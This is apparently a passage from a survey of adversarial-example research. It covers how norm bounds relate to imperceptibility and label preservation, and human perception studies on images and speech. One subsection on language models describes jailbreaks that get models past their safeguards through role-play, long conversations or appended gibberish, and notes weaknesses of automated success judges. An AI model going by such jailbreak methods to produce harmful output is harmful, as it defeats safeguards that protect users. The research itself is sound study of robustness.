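Three kinds of evidence bear on the disagreement: how papers word their definitions, how large a perturbation they allow, and what they check.

The wording of papers favours the imperceptibility reading, especially in introductions. Szegedy et al., Mądry et al., and Hameed and György, whose own method replaces the norm with SSIM, all use the word "imperceptible". Even if this reading is a misconception about the purpose of the test, as Goodfellow says, it fits the early papers. He acknowledges that the original paper, which he co-authored, used "adversarial example" for examples made with a small or imperceptible change.

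Papers differ more in how they justify the bound itself. Carlini et al. and Croce et al. refer to the true label, while Mądry et al. and Zhang and Evans refer to perception. Some papers contain both ideas. Croce et al. define the allowed set by the true label, but they also write that common image corruptions, which their leaderboard covers too, "are not imperceptible", "unlike" norm-bounded perturbations.

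The bounds researchers have used are more informative, because the two accounts imply different sizes. If the change has to be imperceptible, ε should be just below the size at which people begin to notice it. If the bound is there so that the original label can be reused for the changed image, ε should be much larger, just below the size at which the class changes. The following table converts several L-infinity bounds to the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file.

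| Source | Images | Bound, in steps of 255 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | ImageNet photograph | about 1 or less | as small as the smallest difference an image file stores |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | MNIST digits | 64 (ε = 0.25) | people can still read the digits |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | MNIST digits | 77 (ε = 0.3) | captures perceptual similarity |
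| Elsayed and colleagues, 2018 | ImageNet photographs | 32 | noticeable, but the class stays the same |
| Croce and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8 | the true label should stay the same |
| Croce and colleagues, 2020 | ImageNet photographs | 4 | the true label should stay the same |

The tiny bound in the first row can be justified without appealing to human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to changes that are all too small for the camera or file format to record. This argument only covers changes of about one step. At that size the two accounts must agree, because a change that disappears when the image is saved can't be noticed or alter what the image shows.

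MNIST digits show clearly how the accounts differ. Almost every pixel is either ink (close to 1) or background (close to 0). If each pixel can change by at most ε, an ink pixel at 1 can fall to 1 − ε and a background pixel at 0 can rise to ε, which leaves a gap of at least 1 − 2ε between them. That gap is 0.5 when ε is 0.25, and 0.4 when ε is 0.3. For a digit made only of pure black and pure white, a program could therefore undo the attack by turning every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. The attack can't erase the digit, even though it can add easily visible grey patches, up to 77 steps out of 255 brighter than the black background. Goodfellow and colleagues argue similarly that each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", and that a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of 0.5.

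The bound on perturbations of digit images therefore makes sense as a way to copy labels from the original images to the perturbed ones, but very little sense as a limit on visibility. The paper by Mądry and colleagues is an especially clear case. Its introduction describes changes that people can't perceive, but the survey by Gilmer and colleagues cites it as a paper with perceptible perturbations.

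The case is less clear for colour photographs, which are full of intermediate values, so the argument about ink doesn't apply. A bound of 8/255 is close to the limit of what people notice. In the study of face photographs described in the first section, volunteers did no better than chance at 4/255 but somewhat better at 8/255. That study used different pictures, but it suggests that a researcher who cared about visibility might choose a bound of about 8/255 or slightly less.

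The ImageNet bounds are harder to explain as label copying. Elsayed and colleagues used 32 steps and report that the images kept their class when people had unlimited time to look. Croce and colleagues allow only 4. If researchers made ε as large as the class permits, the standard bound for these photographs ought to be higher. The labels may explain part of the gap. Elsayed and colleagues merged detailed ImageNet classes into six broad ones, such as "dog" and "cat", and noise that leaves a dog recognisable could still hide the markings that identify its breed. The standard bound may also be lower because a benchmark needs a bound at which good classifiers do better than bad ones, and at 32 steps they might all score close to zero.

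Croce and colleagues use bounds already established in the literature. They say researchers chose these values so that the label should stay the same for every ordinary image. Keeping the same values lets people compare a new defence with old ones, but a bound can then stay in use after the reason for choosing it no longer applies.

The standard test doesn't check whether the changes to an image are visible or whether its label stays correct. With the software that Croce and colleagues provide, a user names a model, a dataset and a norm, and gets back the accuracy with and without attack. No person sees the altered images. The omission is partly justified because label propagation is meant to avoid asking people about every image. But somebody still has to establish that labels stay correct at the chosen bound, and anyone who calls that bound imperceptible has to run a discrimination test.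 Either check would need only a sample of images for each kind of picture and each bound.

Any support the papers give for their bounds is often brief. Goodfellow and colleagues say in a footnote that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Guo and colleagues illustrate imperceptibility with a photograph of a robin altered by up to 4/255, and recommend measuring it with formulas such as SSIM and LPIPS, which estimate closeness instead. In two of the larger studies described earlier, Song's group collected labels and Laidlaw's group asked people whether pairs of images looked the same. Both groups had replaced the norm bound with something else, so they had more need to ask people, because their methods could change an image in ways that a norm bound would have ruled out.

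The standard test always depends on label preservation, because it grades the model's answer on the altered input against the original input's label. It doesn't depend on the change being imperceptible, and in the digit tests the changes are visible. Many researchers have used imperceptibility to explain why the label should stay the same and why the attack is worrying. That explanation is reasonable for the smallest perturbation bounds but fails for the largest.

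A classifier that scores well at 8/255 keeps the right answer under small changes to every pixel, provided that those changes preserve the label. Carlini and colleagues accept that this test is highly limited and doesn't match real threats, but argue that a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. They also value the test's precision, because the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute unless its limits are stated.

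### Attacks on language models

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues noted that a small change isn't always the right requirement. Someone disguising a malicious program can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage and escapes detection. Work on large language models has moved further from the old rules, and *Position* (2025), by Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues, compares the two directly.

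Their main example is the jailbreak, a text input that gets a language model past its safeguards so that it produces harmful content. They explain that image researchers needed a bound because the correct answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the classifier labels it "dog", the classifier is correct. Researchers therefore drew a norm bound around the original image as "a proxy for preserving visual similarity". But a rule against harmful output applies whatever the user types. There is no original label to preserve, so an attack doesn't have to start from an existing input or resemble one.

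As a result, researchers almost always let the attacker use any text. Successful attacks have included role-play, long conversations and gibberish added to the end of a request. Rando and colleagues describe this as a shift from constraints that depend on the input to constraints that don't. They don't propose a new definition of an adversarial example, but the practice fits the 2017 definition, under which an input only has to be designed to cause a mistake.

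Without a bound, attacks are harder to compare. A user could type "please repeat" followed by a harmful passage, and the model might repeat it, but this would reveal no interesting weakness. Researchers have no agreed standard for excluding such cases. The norm bound never covered everything that matters, but it let researchers compare two defences on the same test. According to Rando and colleagues, even the simpler problem of defending against norm-bounded attacks remains largely unsolved.

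Judging whether an attack has worked is also harder. In the image test, a program compares the classifier's label with the copied one, but in a jailbreak test, someone has to decide whether a passage of free text is harmful. Early studies searched the answer for particular phrases, and later ones usually ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues report that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. People without expert knowledge also have trouble, for example in deciding whether bomb-making instructions would work. With label propagation, researchers didn't have to judge altered inputs one by one, but they now have a similar task with the outputs.

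Whether a robustness test needs a rule about what the attacker must leave unchanged depends on the task, not on whether the input is an image or a text. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative reads text, but its test needs such a rule because the correct answer depends on the review. If an attacker rewrites a hostile review as praise and the program answers "positive", the attacker has not fooled it.

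## Whether a small numerical change secures any of the three

When the correct answer depends on the image, a robustness test has to limit what the attacker may change, and most researchers use a norm bound for this. How well the bound substitutes for similarity depends on whether a small norm is *necessary* for similarity (every similar pair of images is close under the norm) and whether it is *sufficient* (every pair that is close under the norm is similar). Either condition can hold without the other, and the answers may differ for the three meanings of "similar".

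Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) explain in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that if a small norm isn't necessary for similarity, an attacker who searches only within the bound will miss some well-hidden attacks, and a defence built for the bound may not stop them. They add that if a small norm isn't sufficient, some images within the bound won't be similar to the original, and a classifier trained on them may learn to label images differently than people do.

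### A shift of one pixel

Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels that consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Move the whole pattern one pixel to the right, so that a new stripe enters at the left edge. As in the shifted checkerboard described earlier, black and white change places, so the perturbation is the largest possible for an image of this size:

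- L0: 10,000
- L2: √(10,000 × 1²) = 100
- L-infinity: 1

Yet the two images look almost the same. To tell them apart side by side, a viewer would have to find an edge and check the colour of the outermost stripe. A viewer who switched between them in the same place might see the pattern jump, so whether they are indistinguishable depends on the viewing conditions.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every one of them by the full 8/255, the L2 norm is (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. The L2 norm of the stripe shift is more than eight times as large, even though the striped image has a fifteenth as many values. In the striped image, a bound of 8/255 would allow an L2 norm of at most about 3.1.

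Photographs contain less fine detail than the stripes, but moving them slightly still produces large norms. Sharif and colleagues measured two photographs, of a dog and a horse, that Engstrom's group had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a classifier. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image changed. The L-infinity distances were at least 0.87 and the L2 distances at least 15.83, whereas an L-infinity bound of 8/255 limits the L2 distance to 1.74 for images of this size. Viewers could probably see that the animals had moved, but the pictures look much alike and show the same animals.

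A small norm is therefore not necessary for any of the three meanings. For content, the digits with repainted backgrounds had already shown this.

Someone who defends norm bounds can accept all of this. A test within 8/255 doesn't have to cover every attack, as long as a good classifier should withstand the changes it does cover. This defence requires every change within the bound to preserve at least the input's content.

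### Asking people to label altered images

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in total. Separate groups labelled different versions of the same images, and each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels for each. The researchers didn't ask participants how similar two images were, because images can be alike in too many ways. They reasoned that two versions are definitely dissimilar if the groups disagree about what the image shows, but only likely to be similar if the groups agree.

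In each study, one group saw the original images, a second saw images altered to fool a classifier but not people, and a third saw images altered by a comparable amount to fool both. For the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. For the other two studies, a program altered 100 small CIFAR-10 photographs. The target was a high SSIM with the original for images meant to fool only the classifier, and a low SSIM for images meant to fool people too.

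| Size of the change | Originals labelled correctly | Altered to fool only the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns in each row describe changes of about the same size, so the norm alone can't determine whether people will still recognise the image. The result is clearest for the digits, where people scored 3%. Guessing among ten labels would score 10%, which suggests that people were reading a different digit. Their confidence was high, averaging 4.19 out of 5. For the photographs in the last column, average confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many of them had become hard to recognise.

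The results show more about content than about closeness in appearance. Sharif and colleagues conclude that images with different labels are not perceptually similar, but a 4 that becomes a 9 through one added stroke may still look much like the original. Its content has changed, and anyone who reads one image as a 4 and the other as a 9 can tell them apart, but the two could still count as similar if "similar" means close in appearance.

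The changes to the photographs were also large. An L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual bound for CIFAR-10. An L2 norm of 6 equals a change of about 28 steps to each of the 3,072 values. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might be enough, and stress that their results don't show that the images in earlier papers were perceptibly different from the originals.

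One suggestion is to set a separate threshold for each image, but doing this on a large scale would need an automatic method. Combining measures doesn't necessarily help either. A definition that accepts any image within a norm bound of the original *or* a slight rotation of it includes the rotated dog, but it still includes the edited digits.

### Which norm keeps the digits apart

Some norms are more useful than others for preserving content. Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, which gave the L2 distances in the first section, also covers the other norms, including L1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels).

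| Norm | Closest pair of different digits | A 4 and a noisy copy of it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 63 (a 3 and a 7) | 784 |
| L1 | 19.9 (a 7 and a 9) | 116 |
| L2 | 2.83 (a 4 and a 9) | 4.8 |
| L-infinity | 0.76 (a 4 and a 9) | 0.3 |

Under L0, L1 and L2, the noisy copy is further from its original than some images of different digits are from each other. An L2 bound large enough to allow this noise would also allow an attacker to turn one of those 4s into a 9. L-infinity reverses the order because it limits the change to each pixel, and erasing or drawing a stroke concentrates the change on a few pixels. Goodfellow mainly aims to discourage the use of L2, and he notes that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

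An L-infinity bound below 0.76 can still be unsafe, because 0.76 is the distance between two existing digits, and an attacker can make images that lie between them. The pixel-by-pixel average of the 4 and the 9 is within 0.38 of both. With a bound of 0.4, the standard test would require the label "4" for this image if the attacker started from the 4 and "9" if the attacker started from the 9, and no classifier can satisfy both requirements. A bound of 0.3 removes this conflict, but people may still read some images within that distance as a different digit.

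### Attacks that change the class but not the answer

An *invariance attack* looks for such images. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but keeps the correct label. An invariance attack does the opposite. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define its result as an image x* for which

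f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier and O gives the correct label, in practice the one people choose. They also require x* to show a recognisable digit, so an attacker can't succeed by ruining the image.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5, which undoes most L-infinity attacks on digits. But an attacker can add grey strokes with values just below 0.5 that make a 1 look like a 4 to people. The rounding removes the strokes, so the classifier still labels the image "1".

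If people read the grey strokes as ink and see another digit, the copied label is wrong even if a program can recover the original digit. This limits the earlier argument that a bound of 0.3 is safe for MNIST because such recovery is possible.

The two papers describe an automatic attack that works without access to the classifier. For an L-infinity bound, it works as follows:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and collect training images of a chosen different digit, such as a 3.
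2. Rotate, shift, stretch and resize those images slightly, and keep the version that is closest to the 8.
3. Move each pixel of the 8 towards the corresponding pixel of that 3, by no more than ε.

The L0 version compares the two digits and copies only the groups of pixels that seem to matter for the class. It changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits. Tramèr and colleagues report how often people gave an altered digit a new label, and how often two classifiers agreed with the new label.

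| Attack | People gave a new label | Undefended classifier agreed | Classifier trained against L-infinity changes up to 0.3 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The first column may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues say they counted a new label only if at least 70% of people agreed on it, but by that rule Jacobsen and colleagues count 48% for the L0 attack and 14% for L-infinity at 0.3. The column's higher figures probably include images with weaker agreement. Either way, a bound of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that a digit keeps its label. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within a bound of 0.4, and people gave a new label to 88% of them, a much higher share than for the digits the program altered at that bound.

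The defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one in every row, but only the 0.3 row tests the defended classifier on the kind and size of change it was trained to withstand. That row covers only about 21 images, and in the 2019 paper the undefended classifier also scored 0% there. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence that the defence caused the problem. They trained a series of classifiers against increasingly large perturbations, and the larger the perturbations, the less often the classifiers agreed with people on the relabelled digits.

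They also tested a classifier proven to give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered the original labels, many of which people no longer thought were right after the changes.

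A classifier can achieve this because MNIST contains clues that are reliable within the collection but don't define the digits. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't destroy that clue. But an 8 drawn with a thin pen has fewer bright pixels and is still an 8. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by adding small rotations and shifts during training, but classifiers trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

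They argue that no choice of ε can avoid this trade-off if distance in the norm doesn't match changes in the correct label. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 4 into a 9 has an L2 norm of 2.8, and a harmless noisy copy of the 4 lies at a distance of 4.8. A classifier that is robust only up to 2.5 may fail on the noisy copy, but one that is robust up to 5 must also call the 9 a "4". The smallest perturbation that changes the class also varies from image to image, and Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to confuse than others. So a single ε can be too large for one image and too small for another.

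Photographs have the same problem under L2. Jacobsen and colleagues show one labeled "tennis ball" that also contains a strawberry. Removing the ball changes the picture by an L2 distance of 23.2, which is less than the 24.3 of a change they call imperceptible, spread over the whole picture. The same problem can arise in any photograph whose class depends on a small object, because covering the object changes few pixels. A tight L-infinity bound would rule out removing the ball, but it may not prevent changes to texture. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

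### How people do on the standard benchmark

The experiments on photographs described so far used changes larger than the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested that bound. They trained a classifier that labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, a record at the time. Three members of the team labelled the other 2,629 images and rated their own confidence. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, served as a fourth rater.

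The researchers called an altered image *valid* if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the classifier, for example when the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore a poor target, because a classifier would have to label an image "horse" when most people see a dog. The researchers' separate forecast, based on how robustness grew with larger models and more data, also levelled off near 90%. The two figures may agree partly by chance, since they come from very different calculations.

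The human estimate has several weaknesses, which don't all point the same way:

- There were only three human raters, all from the research team and already familiar with CIFAR-10. Other people might do worse.
- The attack didn't cause all of their errors. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the study selected the ones that the classifier had failed on.
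- Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. Some may look like another class to people, just as in an invariance attack. If so, 90.46% is too high.

The result also depends on the classifier. An attack on a robust classifier has to make larger changes to features that people also use, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv's group in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. Images that fool an undefended classifier at 8/255 may still be easy for people to label. That wouldn't make the bound sufficient, because the class-changing images are within 8/255 whether or not a particular attack finds them, and attacks are more likely to find them as defences improve.

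Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Their classifier's score then rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. This is a reasonable correction for one classifier, but the attack would make different images for a new classifier, and someone would have to check those too.

### Heavy changes that leave the answer alone

In all of these cases, the image changes more than the classifier's answer does. Borji goes further in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), replacing the upper limit on the perturbation's size with a minimum and searching for changes that keep the classifier's correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept the original label for every image with almost complete confidence, even at an L2 distance of about 16, where the pictures had largely become coloured noise.

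The study's only human data come from a pilot with five participants and 260 judgements. Participants could choose a category or say that they couldn't tell.

| L2 distance from the original | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |

The figure for a distance of 16 comes from only 12 judgements, but the fall is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. At the two largest distances, people said they couldn't tell about 80% of the time. Most of the study's other evidence comes from computer models used in place of people. One of these, a second network, was a poor guide to what people could recognise, because its accuracy at a distance of 16 fell only to 48.5%, far above the human result.

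Unlike the images in an invariance attack, these usually show nothing recognisable, so there is no new label for the classifier to miss. But they do show that a classifier's unchanged answer isn't evidence that the content is still there. A classifier with ordinary robustness training, which had 45% accuracy under a standard attack, also kept its answer on every image.

The pilot also shows that the kind of change matters as well as its size. People did as well on images changed by an L2 distance of 2.5 as on the originals. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of images that people misread after smaller changes, with a bound of 8/255 that limits the L2 distance to 1.74. Borji's attack kept the classifier's answer correct, while the benchmark attack searched for features of another class.

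### At which sizes a bound is safe

Norm bounds are still useful because they are exact, so researchers can compare defences under the same bound and prove guarantees about every image within it. Perceptual metrics match human judgements of similarity better but make such proofs harder.

Defences can still be compared when a few labels are wrong. If about 7% of the altered images are invalid, a classifier that scores 74% is still very probably better than one that scores 60%. Wrong labels matter more when scores are high, because a classifier that scores 97% could beat one that scores 93% by giving images their original labels even where those labels are no longer correct.

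How large a bound can be depends on the images and the norm:

- At about 1/255 under L-infinity, a bound is safe in practice for all three meanings in ordinary viewing, provided that the correct label depends on what people can see.
- At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, most altered images keep their content, but at least a few per cent don't when the attack targets a strong defence. People can also notice some changes of this size, as the study of face photographs found.
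- At about 25/255 on CIFAR-10, the bound is too large to preserve content, as Sharif and colleagues found.
- For MNIST digits, 0.3 is already too large to guarantee the label, and at 0.4 a person can change most digits into others.

None of these studies asked people about images altered at the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255. Broad classes probably stay recognisable at that bound, since they did at 32/255 in the study by Elsayed's group. Researchers would need to show people a sample of the altered images to check this for closely related breeds, or for attacks on classifiers much stronger than today's.

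## What people notice when they are tested

Participants in Sharif's and Bartoldson's studies named what an altered image showed. Their answers show whether they could still recognize the content, but not whether they noticed the change. Other researchers have asked people different questions and concluded in each case that the change is "imperceptible", but whether that follows depends on the question asked.

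| Question put to people | What it tests | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which one is altered? Which one is X? Are these the same? | whether people can tell the two apart | how large a difference is once someone notices it |
| Which is closer to the original? How does this compare with it? | closeness | whether people could still tell the two apart |
| Does this look or sound altered? | whether the input seems authentic on its own | whether it would pass next to the original |
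| What does this show or say? | content | whether people noticed a change |

### Telling photographs apart

The attack in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* is meant to protect people by altering their photographs so that an image generator trained on the altered copies produces distorted pictures instead of a good likeness. To find out whether people could see the alteration, the researchers showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of face photographs at each of three L-infinity bounds, which gave 780 judgements per bound. Each pair showed the original and the altered copy side by side, and the volunteers were asked which was perturbed. They could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same".

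The error rates were 65.0% at 4/255, 39.2% at 8/255 and 11.7% at 16/255. Random guessing among the three answers would give an error rate of 66.7%, so the researchers concluded that people performed at chance at 4/255 and could not distinguish the images.

The third answer makes this hard to interpret. The researchers describe only pairs that contained an altered image, so "same" was never correct. Yet it is the natural answer for someone who sees no difference, and a volunteer who always gave it would be wrong every time, which is far worse than chance. The share of changes that people noticed therefore depends on what they did when they noticed nothing:

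| Bound | Correct | Noticed, if the others picked an image at random | Noticed, if the others picked any of the three answers at random | Noticed, if the others always said "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% | not possible | 2.5% | 35% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 22% | 41% | 61% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 77% | 82% | 88% |

At 4/255, the volunteers might have noticed anywhere from almost none to about a third of the changes. A count of the "same" answers would narrow this range, but the published error rates combine those answers with choices of the wrong image. The researchers also convert their results to a scale on which zero normally means a 50% score, and they treat the value of −0.39 at 4/255 as confirmation that the images were indistinguishable. But that scale is designed for two answers, and a score of about 35% converts to roughly −0.39. The value is negative because the volunteers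 had a third answer, "same", and it adds no independent evidence.

The result at 16/255 is reliable, because people found the altered image almost nine times out of ten. For the smaller bounds, a better design would include some identical pairs. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes such a test for sound. In it, 35 listeners heard 30 pairs, nine of them identical, and said whether each pair differed.

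### ABX tests on speech

Researchers who attack speech systems have used ABX tests since at least 2017. Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, altered recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed them wrongly. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples*, attacked programs that check a speaker's identity. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021) covers networks trained on unlabelled speech and then used for many tasks. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, made noise-removal programs turn clear speech into gibberish.

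The table gives their results, along with two calculations. The share noticed assumes that people guess whenever they don't hear a difference. The last column is the probability that people would score at least as well by guessing every time, if every answer were independent.

| Study | Judgements | Correct | Differences noticed | Guessers would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisse and colleagues | at least 900 | 53.7% | 7% | about 1% of the time |
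| Kreuk and colleagues | 400 | 54% | 8% | about 6% |
| *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* | 180 | 58.9% | 18% | about 1% |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | 180 | 59% | 18% | about 1% |

All four scores are above 50%, and all four papers present them as evidence that the change is hard or impossible to hear. Cisse and colleagues write that the difference was not statistically significant. But with 900 independent answers, a score of 53.7% would be significant. With enough answers, even a score close to 50% can be good evidence that people hear something.

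The answers were not independent, though. One listener may have sharp ears, and one clip may have an audible click that everybody notices. Fifteen people who hear the same click provide less evidence about the attack in general than fifteen people who each hear a different clip. Schwarzer and colleagues, who played the same 12 pairs to 15 audio and multimedia researchers, accounted for this by repeatedly resampling both the people and the clips to see how much the average depended on each. The lower limit for average accuracy was 47.8%, so they could not rule out guessing. They acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found a significant difference.

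They call the result "preliminary support" for imperceptibility, which is fair as long as "preliminary" is taken seriously. Their best estimate is still that listeners noticed nearly one difference in five, and they didn't run an equivalence test. Adding clips would help more than adding listeners, because 12 clips can't represent everything the attack might produce.

Kreuk and colleagues compared the altered recording with the original after rebuilding both from a simplified description of their frequencies, a step that can itself add artefacts. Their result suggests that people rarely distinguished the two rebuilt recordings. People might have found it easier to tell the altered recording from an untouched original.

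### Hiding noise under speech

Some attacks on speech use masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible. For each short slice of the recording, the attack program calculates how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would hear it, and tries to keep the perturbation below that threshold. The perturbation can then carry more energy than a uniform limit on loudness would allow, as long as the speech masks it.

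The calculated threshold only estimates what people can hear. Listeners in earlier studies had heard perturbations that were supposed to be masked, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the threshold by at least 12 decibels, to about a sixteenth of the power or less.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ran one of those studies in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their attack makes a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as any sentence the attacker chooses. They recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed obvious check questions, and gave each person one of three experiments with 20 comparisons. They also compared their attack with an older one that doesn't use masking.

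| Question | Unaltered speech | Masked attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any background noise? (answered "yes") | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of the two is the more natural, original one? (chose the original) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two identical? (answered "yes") | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Listeners noticed the masked perturbation about 5% of the time when they heard one clip, 11% when they judged whether two clips were identical, and 32% when they had to pick the original. These figures use the simplest correction for guessing or false alarms. The recordings came from the same attack, so the large differences come from what listeners were asked, and perhaps partly from the different groups of people.

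Qin and colleagues define an imperceptible example as one that people cannot tell from the original by listening. The score of 66% is evidence that their examples do not meet this definition. They consider the background-noise question the most realistic, since the victim of an attack would hear only one recording, and on that question the difference between 23% and 19% was not significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the altered speech sounds about as clean as ordinary speech when heard alone, but not the stronger claim that people cannot tell it from the original.

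People also improved with practice. Listeners did about three percentage points better in the second half of the session than in the first, so a short test may underestimate what someone familiar with an attack could hear.

Masking doesn't guarantee even the weaker result. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82% of original recordings as clean, but only 36% of those altered by a masked attack. They judged 44% of the altered recordings identical to the original. These figures can vary with the attack, recordings and equipment, so using psychoacoustic masking is not a substitute for a listening test.

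### Comparing with the original

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used MUSHRA, a standard test of audio quality, to measure how close altered recordings were to the originals. Listeners in a MUSHRA test score several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 against a labelled original. The versions include a hidden copy of the original, which a careful listener should score near 100, and a deliberately poor version. Thirty people took part, and the researchers discarded the results of three who failed those checks.

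Listeners rated the masked versions well above an attack without masking, but usually below the original. In one of the nine tests, which used a recording of birdsong, many masked versions scored over 80, close to the original.

*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) includes an "ABX preference test", in which 30 people heard the results of two stages of an attack and said which was more similar to the original voice. Despite the name "ABX", the test had no right answer, because neither version was the original. Listeners favoured the masked version, which shows that masking brought the sound closer to the original. But they could have given the same answer if both versions had been plainly noisy, so the test can't show that either perturbation was inaudible.

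### Looking authentic

*SCOOTER*, the largest of these experiments on images, tests six attacks with no norm bound. It notes that many such attacks are said to produce natural-looking images, but that the evidence from people is inadequate. Three of the six attacks change an image's colours, and the other three redraw all or part of it using diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

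Each of 346 participants rated 100 images, half real and half modified, one at a time on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Six further images served as attention checks.

The researchers chose an equivalence margin of 0.2 points. An attack would pass if the data showed that the average rating of its images was within 0.2 points of the average for genuine images.

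| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Genuine images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

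All six failed. Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin, so the failures can't be explained by the study being too small. On average, people rated the images from every attack as more likely modified than real.

The margin has a weak basis. The researchers derived it from how much the average rating of genuine images varied in their first three experiments. That variation is a reasonable measure of noise in the ratings, but not of how suspicious an image must look before a moderator acts on it. The gaps are so large, though, that a margin two or three times as wide would have led to the same conclusion.

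Two features of the study probably made the alterations easier to spot than they would be elsewhere. The researchers attacked a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary one. Participants also knew to look for modified images, and half the images they saw were modified. The results are therefore good evidence about how well people spot alterations when they are checking for them, but weaker evidence about people who have no reason to suspect an image has been changed.

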